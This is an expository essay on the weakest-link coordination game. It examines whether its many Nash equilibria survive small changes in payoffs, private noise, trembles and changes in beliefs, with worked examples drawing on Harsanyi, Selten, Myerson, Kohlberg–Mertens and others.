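# Do equilibrium predictions survive small changes in payoffs? The weakest-link game as a test case

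## The weakest-link game and four kinds of small change

In a weakest-link game, also called a minimum-effort game, several people each choose how much effort to make. Each player's payoff (a number for how much they value the outcome) rises with the lowest effort in the group and falls with their own effort. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, usually predicts behaviour with the Nash equilibrium, a choice for each player such that nobody gains by changing theirs alone. The weakest-link game has a Nash equilibrium for every effort level the group could settle on, which makes it useful for studying a more general problem. A model of a real situation never has exactly the right payoffs, so we need to know which equilibria would remain if the payoffs, or what the players know about them, were slightly different.

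Crawford (1997), in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*, gives the example of a faculty meeting that cannot start until every member has arrived. Everyone wants it to start on time, but nobody likes waiting, so each member wants to arrive when the last of the others does. If all the others come at nine, it is best to come at nine. If all the others come at ten past, a member who comes at nine waits ten minutes, and one who comes at a quarter past delays the meeting. Any common arrival time can therefore persist, although all the members would prefer an earlier one.

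### Why every common effort is an equilibrium

Write e_i for the effort of player i and min(e) for the lowest effort in the group. Player i then receives

a·min(e) − b·e_i, with a > b > 0.

Each player gains a when the group minimum rises by one unit and loses b for each unit of their own effort. The cost ratio b/a lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose that all n players choose the same effort k. If one player raises effort by d units, the minimum stays at k and that player's payoff falls by b·d. If one player instead lowers effort by d units, the player gains b·d from the lower effort but loses a·d because the minimum falls by d, a net loss of (a − b)·d. Any player who deviates alone therefore ends up worse off, which makes the common effort k a strict Nash equilibrium. This is true for every value of k.

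Unequal efforts cannot be an equilibrium if nobody randomises, because effort above the minimum lowers a player's own payoff and has no other effect. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) states the general rule that the best reply in a weakest-link game is to match the lowest effort among the others.

At a common effort k each player receives (a − b)·k, which grows with k. The equilibria are therefore Pareto-ranked, meaning that of any two, one is better for every player. The players all want the same outcome, and each will choose the effort it requires if the others do, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma each player gains by defecting.

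### A version with two efforts

Let effort be either high (1) or low (0), with a = 4 and b = 1. The payoffs to one player are the same whether the group has three members or five:

| The player's choice | All the others choose high | At least one other chooses low |
|---|---|---|
| High | 4 − 1 = 3 | 0 − 1 = −1 |
| Low | 0 | 0 |

When everybody chooses high ("all-high"), a lone deviator's payoff falls from 3 to 0. When everybody chooses low ("all-low"), a lone deviator's payoff falls from 0 to −1. Both outcomes are strict equilibria, and all-high is better for everyone.

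If a player expects all the others to choose high effort with probability q, high effort has an average payoff of 3q − (1 − q) = 4q − 1 and low effort has a payoff of 0. High effort is therefore the better choice when q is above 1/4, which is the cost ratio b/a. Cartwright (2018), in *The Optimal Strategy in the Minimum Effort Game*, proves more generally that with any number of effort levels, one more unit of effort is worthwhile when the probability that all the others choose at least the higher level is no smaller than the cost ratio.

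The threshold also produces a third equilibrium, in which each player randomises. Cartwright shows that every player must then choose high with probability (b/a)^(1/(n−1)), which is 1/2 in a group of three and about 0.71 in a group of five. Each player is indifferent between the two efforts, so the equilibrium is not strict, and the average payoff is 0, no better than at all-low. If the cost of effort doubles from 1 to 2, the equilibrium probability of high effort in a group of three rises from 0.5 to 0.71, because players stay indifferent at the higher cost only if high effort is more likely to succeed. Few people would expect real players to respond this way. Cartwright also proves that there are no other equilibria. The number of equilibria grows quickly with more effort levels. With the seven that Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil used in their 1990 experiments, there are 7 equilibria without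 randomising and 21 with it.

The payoffs and the definition of Nash equilibrium are therefore not enough to predict an outcome. The definition tests one outcome at a time, checking whether any single player could do better if the others kept their choices. It does not consider how the players came to expect that outcome. Theorists have proposed many refinements, stricter versions of Nash equilibrium meant to remove implausible cases, but Crawford points out that the usual ones do not distinguish between strict equilibria.

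Everybody prefers all-high, and Crawford agrees that choosing the outcome everybody prefers is the "correct" principle for coordinating, but finds this insufficient. A player who sees that all-high is best must also be confident enough that every other player sees it, and trusts the rest to see it, to risk high effort, because one player who doubts this and chooses low effort wastes everybody else's effort.

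### Hunters, chains and unemployment

People described the conflict between a better outcome and a safer one long before game theory. In his 1755 discourse on inequality, Jean-Jacques Rousseau imagined men hunting a deer together. Each has to stay at his post, but will run off after a hare if one passes within reach. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, tells how this story became a game and finds the same structure in David Hume's examples of two men rowing a boat and neighbours draining a meadow. Hume thought two neighbours could easily drain it but a thousand could not.

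In Skyrms's version of the two-person hunt, a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does, a share of the deer is worth 4, and hunting deer alone brings nothing. This is the two-effort game above with b raised from 1 to 3 and 3 added to every payoff. Hunting deer is worthwhile only if a hunter is at least 75% sure that the other will do the same. The threshold is 50% in Crawford's version, where high effort yields 2 or 0 and low effort always yields 1, and 25% in the two-effort game with a = 4 and b = 1. The three games have the same two strict equilibria, but it would be surprising if people behaved the same way in all of them.

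The modern form of the game dates from 1983, when two economists arrived at it separately. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, studied public goods, such as flood protection, which benefit a whole community at once. Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what people contribute. Hirshleifer considered cases in which it is the smallest contribution (the weakest-link rule), as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain, and cases in which it is the largest. He concluded that the usual tendency to provide too little is much weaker under the weakest-link rule.

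That conclusion depends on which equilibrium is chosen. In a correction under the same title, Hirshleifer (1985) redrew the diagram for two people and showed that their reaction curves (each person's best contribution, given the other's) coincide along a stretch of the line where contributions are equal. Every point on that stretch is an equilibrium, and Hirshleifer took the highest as the solution.

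Bryant (1983), in *A Simple Rational Expectations Keynes-type Model*, used the same rule for the opposite purpose. As Cooper and John (1988) set out the model in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, output per person equals the smallest input anyone supplies, and every common input from zero up to some efficient level is an equilibrium. The economy can get stuck at a low one. Cooper and John call this a coordination failure, a state in which everyone would gain if all changed together but no one has a reason to change alone. The same rule therefore supported a hopeful account of public goods and a gloomy account of unemployment, and much of the difference came from which equilibrium the economist had in mind.

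### Four kinds of small change

One way to look for a principled choice among equilibria is to perturb the game, which means changing it by a small amount ε (epsilon) and then making ε smaller and smaller. If an equilibrium disappears however small ε is, it depends on the exact details of the model, which are never exactly right. Game theorists have tried four main kinds of change, which differ in what the players know.

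The simplest kind of small change is a change in payoffs that is common knowledge. For example, high effort might cost one player 1.01 instead of 1, and the whole group reads the new number together on a notice. *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (Morris and Shin, 1996) defines something as common knowledge if all the players know it, all know that all know it, and so on without end. A notice that people read in private does not make the change common knowledge, because each reader may wonder whether the others have read it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* credits the first mathematical analysis of the idea to a 1967 technical report by Friedell and the first full philosophical analysis to David Lewis's 1969 book *Convention*.

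Another kind of small change is a mistake in carrying out a choice. The payoffs stay the same and remain common knowledge, but a player who means to choose high effort sometimes chooses low by accident, or the reverse. If each player slips one time in a hundred, a player who chooses high effort, certain that all the others intend to do the same, still has about a 2% chance of wasting that effort in a group of three and about a 4% chance in a group of five.

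A third possibility is that players see the payoffs with private noise. Suppose the benefit a varies from one occasion to the next and each player gets an estimate with their own small error, so that one sees 4.01 and another 3.98. Every estimate is close to the true value, but the player who sees 4.01 does not know what the others saw, or what they think their fellow players saw, so the value of a is no longer common knowledge.

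Finally, the analyst can alter what players believe about each other's beliefs. With probability close to one, the payoffs are the original ones. In the remaining rare cases, some player's payoffs are quite different (high effort might be worthless to them), and the players have different information about whether such a case has occurred. *Incomplete Information Robustness* (2025) traces the study of equilibria under changes of this sort to Kajii and Morris in 1997. Unlike private noise, which almost certainly produces an error but always a small one, this kind of change is very unlikely to affect payoffs but may change them a lot.

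Morris and Shin use a story adapted from Halpern and Moses to explain why a remote doubt of this last kind can matter. Two generals on separate hills can defeat an enemy in the valley if the enemy is unprepared and both attack at dawn. Only the first general learns whether the enemy is prepared. If the enemy is unprepared, he sends a messenger to tell the second general, who sends back a confirmation. The first general then confirms the confirmation, and so on until a messenger gets lost.

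Suppose that the enemy is prepared one time in twenty and that one messenger in a hundred gets lost. If the generals followed orders, the first would attack whenever the enemy was unprepared, and the second whenever he had received a message. Out of every 100 mornings, the enemy would be unprepared on 95, and both generals would attack on about 94 of those. But the generals choose for themselves, and in Morris and Shin's version the loss from a failed attack is much larger than the gain from a successful one.

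A second general who has heard nothing thinks it 84% likely that the enemy is prepared, so he stays put. If the first general knows that the enemy is unprepared and has sent his message but received no answer, either his messenger or the reply got lost. It is slightly more likely, at 50.25%, that his messenger did. The second general then probably will not attack, and with a heavy loss at stake the first stays put too. The second general can foresee this, so receiving one message is not enough to make him attack either. The same reasoning applies to any number of confirmations, so neither general ever attacks. Rubinstein had published the strategic form of this argument in 1989.

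This argument depends heavily on the payoffs, however. Suppose the generals have the payoffs of the two-effort game, 3 for a joint attack and −1 for a failed one. If the first general gets no answer, there is still a 49.75% chance that his message arrived. If the second general attacks after receiving a single message, attacking is worth about 1 on average to the first general, against 0 for staying put, so he attacks. The chain of doubts ends at its first step, and a joint attack on every morning when the first message gets through is again an equilibrium.

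Morris and Shin also describe how much shared belief players need to coordinate. A fact is common p-belief if everyone believes it with probability at least p, everyone believes with probability at least p that everyone does, and so on. If players can coordinate when the game is common knowledge, they can nearly coordinate when it is common p-belief, for p close enough to one. The generals never reach that level of shared belief, because whoever is waiting for an answer always thinks it slightly more likely than not that his last message was lost, however many earlier ones got through.

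### Persisting and being the only one left

Discussions of robustness often conflate two questions about a perturbed game. The first is whether a given equilibrium persists, meaning that the changed game has an equilibrium close to it. The second is whether the changed game has only one equilibrium, so that the perturbation selects it. In the generals' game, when the payoff from a failed attack is very low, the joint attack does not persist, and never attacking is the only equilibrium left. With payoffs of 3 and −1, the joint attack persists, but never attacking is still an equilibrium, since nobody wants to attack alone. Both predictions then survive lost messages, and the analyst still cannot say which one to expect.

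*State-Robust Nash Predictions In Population Games* (2026) states this limit explicitly. Its test removes predictions that depend on players being exactly indifferent, but every strict equilibrium in which nobody randomises passes. In its example of people choosing between platforms, both outcomes in which the market tips to one platform survive. The paper leaves the choice between them to other considerations, such as welfare, history or institutional design.

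If a perturbation leaves only equilibria close to all-low, all-high does not persist under it, but the persistence of all-high implies nothing about all-low. It also matters whether an equilibrium has to survive every small change of a given kind or only some of them. If the analyst was free to pick the pattern of errors, an equilibrium's survival under that pattern may be very weak support for a prediction. Similarly, if one kind of noise left only all-low and another left only all-high, an analyst would need to know which kind the players face before predicting anything.

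## Small changes in payoffs that everyone knows, 1962 to 1973

A small change in payoffs is easiest to analyse when it is common knowledge, because the players then face another game of the same kind and an analyst can compare the equilibria of the two games directly.

According to *Essential equilibria of n-person noncooperative games* (2000), W. T. Wu and J. H. Jiang introduced the idea of an essential equilibrium in 1962. An equilibrium is essential if every game with nearly the same payoffs has an equilibrium close to it. More exactly, for any positive distance, such as one percentage point in each player's probabilities, there is a size of payoff change, possibly tiny, below which every changed game has an equilibrium within that distance of the original one.

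### Why strict equilibria survive

Every strict equilibrium is essential. Suppose a player who deviates alone loses at least L, and each new payoff differs from the old one by at most δ. At worst, the payoff from staying falls by δ and the payoff from deviating rises by δ, so the loss from deviating shrinks from L to L − 2δ. This is still positive if δ is less than L/2. If this is true for every player, the same choices are a strict equilibrium of the new game.

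Arditti, Como and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Nash Equilibria in Network Games*, turned this bound into a measure. For an equilibrium in which no player randomises, they define the margin of robustness as the size of the smallest payoff change that can break the equilibrium. They prove that this margin is exactly half the smallest loss a player would suffer by deviating.

In the two-effort game with a = 4 and b = 1, a lone deviator from all-high loses 3, so all-high has a margin of 1.5. The smallest change that stops all-high from being an equilibrium lowers one player's payoff from 3 to just under 1.5 and raises that player's deviation payoff from 0 to just over 1.5. A lone deviator from all-low loses 1, so all-low has a margin of 0.5.

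The margin often does not distinguish between equilibria, so these numbers are not a good reason to expect all-high. Let effort run from 1 to 7, with a = 0.20 and b = 0.10. If everyone chooses the same level, a player who raises effort by one unit loses b = 0.10, and one who lowers it by one unit loses a − b = 0.10. Larger deviations lose more, so all seven equilibria have the same margin, 0.05, which is half the smallest loss.

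The margin is also based on the most damaging change possible, which may not resemble any change that happens. If the cost of a unit of effort rises from 0.10 to 0.19 for everybody, the payoff at a common effort of 7 falls by 0.63, more than twelve times the margin. Yet all seven equilibria remain, because the cost is still below the benefit of 0.20.

The margin is also the same for any group size, from Hume's two neighbours to his thousand, because it compares a player's payoffs only when everybody else does what the equilibrium requires. It therefore leaves out the greater chance that somebody will fail in a larger group.

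Arditti and colleagues applied their measure to games in which each player's payoff depends on their neighbours in a network. In one of these, a player gains from every neighbour who makes the same choice and loses from every neighbour who makes the other one. The two equilibria in which the whole network agrees both have the largest margin, so the measure favours them over a split network but does not rank one above the other. If all links count equally, this largest margin is the smallest number of neighbours that any player has.

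They also studied a seven-player network game in which players want to differ from their neighbours. This game has a potential, one function of everybody's choices that changes by exactly what a deviating player gains or loses. The equilibria with the highest potential have a margin of zero because one player is indifferent between the two choices, while another pair of equilibria with a lower potential has a margin of 1. In this example, an arbitrarily small change in payoffs that everyone knows can therefore break the equilibria that maximise the potential. However, Arditti and colleagues note that maximising the potential does make an equilibrium robust in some models of incomplete information.

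### When effort costs nothing

The weakest-link game has equilibria that depend on ties if effort is free. With three players, two effort levels, a = 4 and b = 0, each player receives 4 if all three choose high effort and 0 otherwise.

Five of the eight possible combinations of choices are equilibria. All-high is a strict equilibrium, since a lone deviator loses 4. All-low and the three combinations with exactly two low choices are also equilibria, because nobody can raise the group minimum alone, so each player receives 0 whichever effort they choose. The three combinations with exactly one low choice are not equilibria, because the player who chose low could switch and receive 4 instead of 0.

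Three small changes to the payoffs have very different effects on these five equilibria:

| Choices of players 1, 2 and 3 | High effort costs everyone 0.01 | High effort earns everyone a bonus of 0.01 | Player 1 gets the bonus, the others pay the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, high, high | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| High, low, low | Disappears | Disappears | Survives |
| Low, high, low | Disappears | Disappears | Disappears |
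| Low, low, high | Disappears | Disappears | Disappears |
| Low, low, low | Survives | Disappears | Disappears |

Only all-high survives all of them, and it is the only essential equilibrium of the five. By choosing who gets the bonus, an analyst could keep any one of the other four, which is why the definition asks about every small change. (Selten's trembling-hand perfection, from 1975, also rejects these four, on the ground that players sometimes make mistakes.)

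When everyone else chooses low effort, a player is indifferent between high and low effort, so a bonus of 0.01, or even one millionth, for high effort is enough to stop all-low from being an equilibrium. Small changes in the other players' behaviour cannot restore the indifference. If each of them chooses high effort with probability p, the advantage of high effort is 4p² plus the bonus, which is positive for every p.

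### Equilibria can appear in the limit but not vanish there

When the cost of effort, b, is positive but below 4, the three-player game has the equilibria all-high and all-low and a mixed equilibrium in which each player chooses high with probability √(b/4). This probability is 5% when b = 0.01 and 0.5% when b = 0.0001. As b approaches zero, the mixed equilibrium converges to all-low, which is still an equilibrium when b = 0.

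More generally, suppose the payoffs in a sequence of games approach those of the original game. If we choose one equilibrium from each game and these equilibria converge, their limit is an equilibrium of the original game. No player gains by deviating in any game of the sequence. The gain from deviating is computed from payoffs and probabilities by adding and multiplying, so it changes continuously with them and cannot be positive in the limit.

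The converse is false, because an equilibrium can disappear after a small change in payoffs. All-low is an equilibrium when effort is free and earns no bonus, but any bonus for effort, however small, makes all-high the only equilibrium. As the bonus shrinks to zero, the equilibrium therefore stays at all-high and does not approach all-low.

The rule implies that a unique equilibrium is always essential, even if it involves randomising. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and choices has at least one equilibrium if players can randomise, so the nearby games must have equilibria. When the original game has only one equilibrium, those equilibria must converge to it as the changes in payoffs shrink.

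### Almost every game is free of the problem

Ties like the ones in the costless game are rare if payoffs can be any numbers. Harsanyi makes "rare" precise in *Oddness of the Number of Equilibrium Points* (1973). A game with three players and two effort levels has eight outcomes with three payoffs each, so 24 numbers describe it, and each such game is a point in a 24-dimensional space. A statement is true for almost all games if the exceptions form a closed set of measure zero. Measure zero means that a game whose 24 payoffs are drawn at random from a smooth distribution has probability zero of being an exception. Closed means that every game that is not an exception is surrounded by other games that are not exceptions, so a small enough error in its payoffs cannot turn it into one.

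For almost all games, every equilibrium is essential. *Strategic Equilibrium* (van Damme, 2002) explains this using what Harsanyi called regular equilibria. An equilibrium satisfies a set of equations in the players' probabilities, and it is regular if the matrix of partial derivatives of these equations has a nonzero determinant there. The implicit function theorem then guarantees that when the payoffs change slightly, exactly one equilibrium remains nearby and it moves continuously with the payoffs. Every strict equilibrium is regular, and almost all games have only regular equilibria.

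The mixed equilibrium of the running example shows how an equilibrium can survive a small change in payoffs even though every player is indifferent. With three players, a = 4 and b = 1, each chooses high with probability 1/2. Suppose that a notice raises player 1's cost to 1.01. Player 1 is indifferent only if 4 times the probability that both others choose high equals 1.01, so players 2 and 3 must each choose high with probability 0.5025. They are indifferent only if player 1 chooses high with probability 0.4975. Each probability moves by about a quarter of a percentage point, whereas in the costless game no adjustment could have offset a bonus.

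All three equilibria of the running example are therefore essential. They are also strongly stable, a stronger property that Kojima, Okada and Shindoh introduced in 1985 in *Strongly Stable Equilibrium Points of N-Person Noncooperative Games*. A strongly stable equilibrium changes continuously and uniquely under any small change in payoffs. The abstract mentions a three-player game with two equilibria in which some player has an equally good choice that they never use. Only one is strongly stable, so such a choice does not always make an equilibrium fragile.

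Harsanyi's main result is a new proof that almost all games have a finite and odd number of equilibria, which Wilson had proved in 1971. He mixes each player's payoff with a penalty that grows without limit as the probability of any choice approaches zero. When the penalty has all the weight, the only equilibrium is for every player to give each choice the same probability. He then reduces the weight to zero and tracks how the equilibria change.

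In the running example, if we follow only equilibria in which all three players behave alike, one stays at probability 1/2 throughout and ends as the mixed equilibrium. Two more appear together when the weight on the penalty falls to about 0.35. As the weight falls further, one of these moves to all-high and the other to all-low. New equilibria appear in pairs, so the total stays odd.

With seven effort levels, Cartwright counts 7 equilibria without randomising and 21 with it, 28 in total. Since 28 is even, the game must be one of the exceptions. It is an exception because its cost of effort rises in a straight line. With a = 0.20 and b = 0.10 again, suppose that players randomise between efforts 1 and 3, so that the chance that all the others choose 3 is 1/2. Effort 2 then gives exactly the same payoff as efforts 1 and 3, although nobody chooses it.

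A bonus of 0.001 for effort 2 eliminates the equilibrium in which players randomise between 1 and 3, so that equilibrium is not essential. With the bonus, players would be willing to use both 1 and 3 only if the others were more likely to all choose at least 3 than to all choose at least 2, which is impossible. The same argument applies to every pair of efforts that are not neighbours, which is 15 of the 21 pairs. If each further unit of effort costs very slightly more than the one before, all 15 of these equilibria disappear and 13 remain, an odd number. Van Damme reports that a regular game with k equilibria without randomising has at least k − 1 with it. The game with these costs has seven equilibria without randomising and six with it, which is the minimum.

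A rare kind of game can therefore turn up often in practice, because modelers do not draw payoffs at random. They choose linear functions for convenience, or set a cost to zero because it is small. Van Damme makes a similar point about games in which players move in turn. If one player's early move ends the game, the later players' plans don't affect the payoffs, so the payoff table has many ties.

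The result for almost all games does not settle which equilibrium to expect. *Refinements of Nash Equilibrium*, an earlier survey (van Damme, 1991), distinguishes three questions: which agreements are self-enforcing, how players reach one, and which one they are likely to reach. Essential equilibrium addresses only the first, and it excludes no equilibrium in the running example.

Doraszelski and Escobar (2009), in *A Theory of Regular Markov Perfect Equilibria in Dynamic Stochastic Games*, face the same difficulty in models that economists use to simulate new policies. They extend Harsanyi's results to games played over time and remark that little is known about which equilibrium players will choose after a change. However, they can identify the equilibrium that continues the old one, and if the change is small, players are likely to move to it under a variety of learning processes. This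 suggests that when the cost of effort in the weakest-link game changes from 1 to 1.01, a group at all-low or all-high will probably stay where it is. Predicting the outcome therefore requires knowing where the group started.

### Small private shocks and the mixed equilibrium

Mixed equilibria have a problem even when they are essential. A player who is indifferent between high and low has no reason to choose high with probability exactly 1/2. The probability is 1/2 only because that keeps the other players indifferent, and it is hard to see why anybody would randomise for that purpose.

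Harsanyi proposed an answer in 1973, which van Damme sets out. In his model, each player's payoffs contain a small random disturbance that only that player observes. The disturbances are independent, so a player's own disturbance gives no information about anybody else's. Each player chooses whichever action is best given their own payoffs and how likely they think the others are to choose each action.

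In the running example with three players, let each player's cost of high effort be a random number, evenly distributed between 0.9 and 1.1. Suppose everybody chooses high when their own cost is below 1 and low when it is above. Half of all possible costs are below 1, so the probability that both of the other players choose high is 1/4, and high effort brings an average benefit of 4 × 1/4 = 1. High effort is worthwhile exactly when the player's own cost is below 1, so the rule is an equilibrium. Nobody chooses at random, and only a player whose cost is exactly 1 is indifferent, which happens with probability zero.

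With five players, the cutoff cost is about 1.043, and 71.5% of players have costs below it. If costs lie between 0.99 and 1.01 instead, the share is 70.8%. As the range shrinks further, the share approaches 70.7%, the probability in the mixed equilibrium without disturbances. So the probabilities in a mixed equilibrium can describe what players expect of each other when each has a small private reason for their choice.

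Harsanyi's theorem covers every regular game. If the disturbances are small enough, the disturbed game has exactly one pattern of expectations close to each equilibrium of the original game, and no others. All-high and all-low survive too. If everybody expects the others to choose high, a player with a cost of 1.1 still gains 2.9 by doing the same, and if everybody expects low, a player with a cost of 0.9 would lose 0.9 by choosing high. Shocks of this kind, independent and shrinking to zero, therefore leave the number of predictions unchanged. (Theorists who later applied random payoffs to the weakest-link game kept the shocks at a fixed size.)

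The mixed equilibrium is still a poor forecast of what a group will do. Suppose there are three players, with costs between 0.9 and 1.1. If each player expects the others to choose high with probability 0.55 instead of 0.5, high effort brings an average benefit of 1.21. This is above the highest possible cost, so all three choose high. If they expect 0.45, the benefit is 0.81, below the lowest possible cost, and all three choose low. A small mistake in expectations moves the group to one of the strict equilibria, and it does not return to the mixed one.

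## Trembling hands and strategic stability, from 1975

Both strict equilibria of the running example survive small changes in payoffs that everyone knows. Another way to test an equilibrium is to keep the payoffs fixed and suppose that players sometimes make mistakes. The German economist Reinhard Selten developed this idea for games where players take turns, in which an equilibrium can depend on what a player plans to do in a situation that never arises.

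Suppose two players play the weakest-link game with a = 4 and b = 1, but one of them, the leader, chooses first and the other, the follower, sees the choice. If the leader chooses high, the follower gets 3 from high effort and 0 from low, so the follower should choose high. Yet there is a Nash equilibrium in which the leader chooses low and the follower plans to choose low whatever the leader does. The leader cannot gain by switching, because the follower would not match the effort. Planning to answer high with low does not reduce the follower's payoff, because the leader never chooses high.

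In 1965 Selten excluded plans like this by requiring the players' plans to form an equilibrium in every part of the game that is a complete game on its own, even if play never gets there. This did not resolve every difficulty about unreached parts of a game, so Selten (1975) gave a new definition in *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games* and said that calling the old concept "perfect" had been premature.

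The new definition gives every player a small minimum probability for each choice, so that every choice is sometimes made. In an equilibrium of this constrained game, players make inferior choices only as often as the minimums force them to. An equilibrium of the original game is trembling-hand perfect if, for some sequence of minimums shrinking to zero, it is the limit of equilibria of the constrained games. In the leader's game, the leader must sometimes choose high by mistake, and the follower's plan then loses the follower 3. The plan is not a best reply however rare the mistakes are, so the equilibrium fails the test.

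### Free effort and costly effort

The test also rules out equilibria when all players choose at once. With three players, a = 4 and free effort, the game has five equilibria in which nobody randomises. Suppose each player must make each choice with a probability of at least 1%. High effort then brings a player at least 4 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0004 on average, because each of the other two chooses high at least 1% of the time, while low effort brings 0. All three therefore choose high as often as they can, 99% of the time, and this is the only equilibrium of the constrained game. The same argument works for any positive minimums. As the minimums shrink to zero, the equilibrium approaches all-high, which is therefore the only perfect equilibrium.

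When effort is free, low effort is weakly dominated, meaning that it is never better than high effort and is sometimes worse. Any chance that the others choose high effort therefore makes high effort the better choice.

When effort costs 1, the cost outweighs that tiny benefit. If the others intend to choose low but each chooses high 1% of the time, high effort is worth 0.0004 − 1 = −0.9996 and low effort is worth 0, so all-low survives. If the others intend to choose high but each chooses low 1% of the time, high effort is worth 4 × 0.99² − 1, or about 2.92, so all-high survives too.

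All-low is trembling-hand perfect even if high effort costs only 0.01. At that cost, high effort would be the better choice only if each of the others chose it by mistake more than 5% of the time, and the definition lets the probability of mistakes shrink to zero while the cost stays fixed. A modeller who rounds the cost down to 0 therefore removes all-low from the predictions.

The same reasoning applies to strict equilibria in general. Suppose a lone deviator loses L when everyone else plays the equilibrium, and gains at most G when somebody else makes a mistake. If the probability that somebody else makes a mistake is q, staying is better as long as (1 − q)·L is greater than q·G. Since L is positive, this is true for small enough q, whatever pattern the mistakes follow. In a weakest-link game with costly effort, every common effort level is a strict equilibrium and therefore trembling-hand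 perfect.

### How common the mistakes would have to be

The definition concerns only vanishing mistakes, so it doesn't measure how likely mistakes can become before an equilibrium fails. In the running example, if each of the others independently chooses low by mistake with probability ε, the expected payoff from high effort is 4(1 − ε)^(n−1) − 1. High effort stops being the better choice when ε reaches 50% in a group of three, or 29.3% in a group of five. In the all-low equilibrium, where ε is the probability of choosing high by mistake, high effort becomes the better choice when 4ε^(n−1) exceeds 1.

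| Players | Mistake rate at which high effort stops paying at all-high | Mistake rate at which high effort starts paying at all-low |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 25% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 29.3% | 70.7% |
| 10 | 14.3% | 85.7% |
| 100 | 1.4% | 98.6% |

Each row adds up to 100% because both thresholds come from the mixed equilibrium. High effort is the better choice whenever each of the other players chooses it with a higher probability than in that equilibrium. A higher cost makes all-high more fragile. With b = 3, its thresholds fall to 13.4% for three players and 6.9% for five.

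In large groups, all-high is thus far more sensitive to mistakes than all-low, but both are trembling-hand perfect for every group size. Crawford applies the same reasoning to players' confidence. If each player independently has some chance of doubting that all-high is the obvious choice, a larger group is more likely to include a doubter.

### Cheap mistakes and expensive ones

Trembling-hand perfection puts no limits on which mistakes are more common, so an unlikely pattern of mistakes can justify an odd equilibrium. In the two-player game with free effort and a = 4, we can add a third choice, sabotage, which costs the saboteur 10 whatever happens and costs the other player 2 if that player chose high effort. Nobody would want to choose sabotage, but suppose players who intend to choose low effort mistakenly choose sabotage three times as often as high effort. If they choose high effort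 with probability p, the other player's expected payoff is 4p − 2·3p = −2p from high effort and 0 from low effort. All-low is now trembling-hand perfect, although it was not before sabotage was added.

Roger Myerson's proper equilibrium, from 1978, excludes this pattern by assuming that players make mistakes with large losses much less often than mistakes with small ones. For a small number ε, every player makes every choice with some positive probability, but makes a worse reply at most ε times as often as a better one. An equilibrium is proper if it is the limit of such patterns as ε shrinks to zero. When the other player nearly always chooses low, a player who chooses high by mistake loses almost nothing, while one who chooses sabotage loses 10. Sabotage must therefore be at most ε times as likely as high effort, which makes high effort worth at least (4 − 2ε)·p, where p is the probability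 of high effort. This is positive, so all-low is not proper. Myerson showed that every proper equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect and that every game has at least one.

With two effort levels and no sabotage, each player can make only one mistake, so there is nothing to rank, and both all-high and all-low are proper when effort is costly. Adding more effort levels does not change this. Let effort run from 1 to 7, with a = 0.20 and b = 0.10. If the others all choose 7, choosing 6 by mistake lowers a player's payoff by 0.10, choosing 5 lowers it by 0.20, and so on. Suppose that 6 is a hundredth as likely as 7, 5 a hundredth as likely as 6, and so on down to 1. In any group of up to 69 players, effort 7 is still the best reply, because the others are more than 50% likely to all choose 7. For larger groups, a smaller ratio than a hundredth gives the same result. Each of the lower common levels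 is proper too, because it is also a strict equilibrium.

### Surviving every pattern of mistakes

An equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect if it survives one pattern of vanishing mistakes. Surviving every pattern would be more convincing, but in some games no equilibrium does. Suppose player 2 has a choice that is best whatever player 1 does, but can err to the left or to the right. Player 1 is indifferent between up and down unless player 2 errs. Up is better after an error to the left and down after an error to the right, so player 1 should choose based on which error is more common. Neither the equilibrium with up nor the one with down survives every pattern, but for any pattern, the game with mistakes has an equilibrium close to one of the two.

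For this reason Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens defined strategic stability, in 1986, as a property of sets of equilibria. As Govindan and Wilson (2025) restate the definition in *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection in Generic Extensive-Form Games*, a set of equilibria is stable if, whenever the minimum probabilities of mistakes are small enough, the game with those minimums imposed has an equilibrium close to the set, and if no smaller closed set has this property.

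When effort is free, every constrained game has only one equilibrium, and it is close to all-high, so the only stable set contains just all-high. When effort costs 1, all-high and all-low are each a stable set on their own, because a strict best reply stays best under every pattern of rare mistakes. The mixed equilibrium is a third stable set. With three players, each player chooses each effort half the time, which already satisfies any small minimum probability on each effort. Stability, the most demanding of these tests, therefore eliminates none of the three equilibria in the running example.

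### Mistakes as doubts about payoffs

*Refinements and higher-order beliefs* (Kajii and Morris, 2020) recounts an objection that David Kreps and others raised to this approach. Refinements rely on players making mistakes but don't explain why they would, as a complete theory should. One possible explanation is that some players have different payoffs from those in the model. Suppose each player has a 1% chance of being committed to high effort and a 1% chance of being committed to low effort, perhaps because of a private reward. A player with the ordinary payoffs then faces the same risks as if the others made mistakes.

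Kajii and Morris show that the correspondence is exact when the players' commitments are independent. An equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect if and only if it is the limit of equilibrium play in some sequence of games in which every commitment is possible and the probability of commitment goes to zero. It forms a stable set by itself if and only if it is the limit of equilibrium play for every sequence of independent commitments whose probabilities go to zero.

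In these games, players without a commitment have exactly the payoffs in the model. Fudenberg, Kreps and Levine (1988), in *On the Robustness of Equilibrium Refinements*, drop this assumption. They argue that an analyst who can reject an equilibrium in a model, but not in other models arbitrarily close to it, should hesitate to reject it. They call an equilibrium near strict if it is the limit of strict equilibria of games that approach the original one, and consider only equilibria in which nobody randomises.

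If the changed payoffs are common knowledge and all players choose at the same time, every equilibrium without randomising is near strict. The proof adds a small bonus to every player's payoff at the equilibrium outcome, which a lone deviator loses. All five equilibria of the game with free effort are therefore near strict, including all-low. If each player receives 0.01 when all three choose low, all-low withstands any mistake rate below 4.8%. Fudenberg and colleagues use nearly the same example, a two-player game that pays each player 1 if both make a particular choice and 0 otherwise.

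All-low can be near strict without being essential, because a near strict equilibrium only has to be close to a strict equilibrium in some nearby games, not all. Near strictness is therefore a reason to keep all-low as a possible outcome, but not to predict it.

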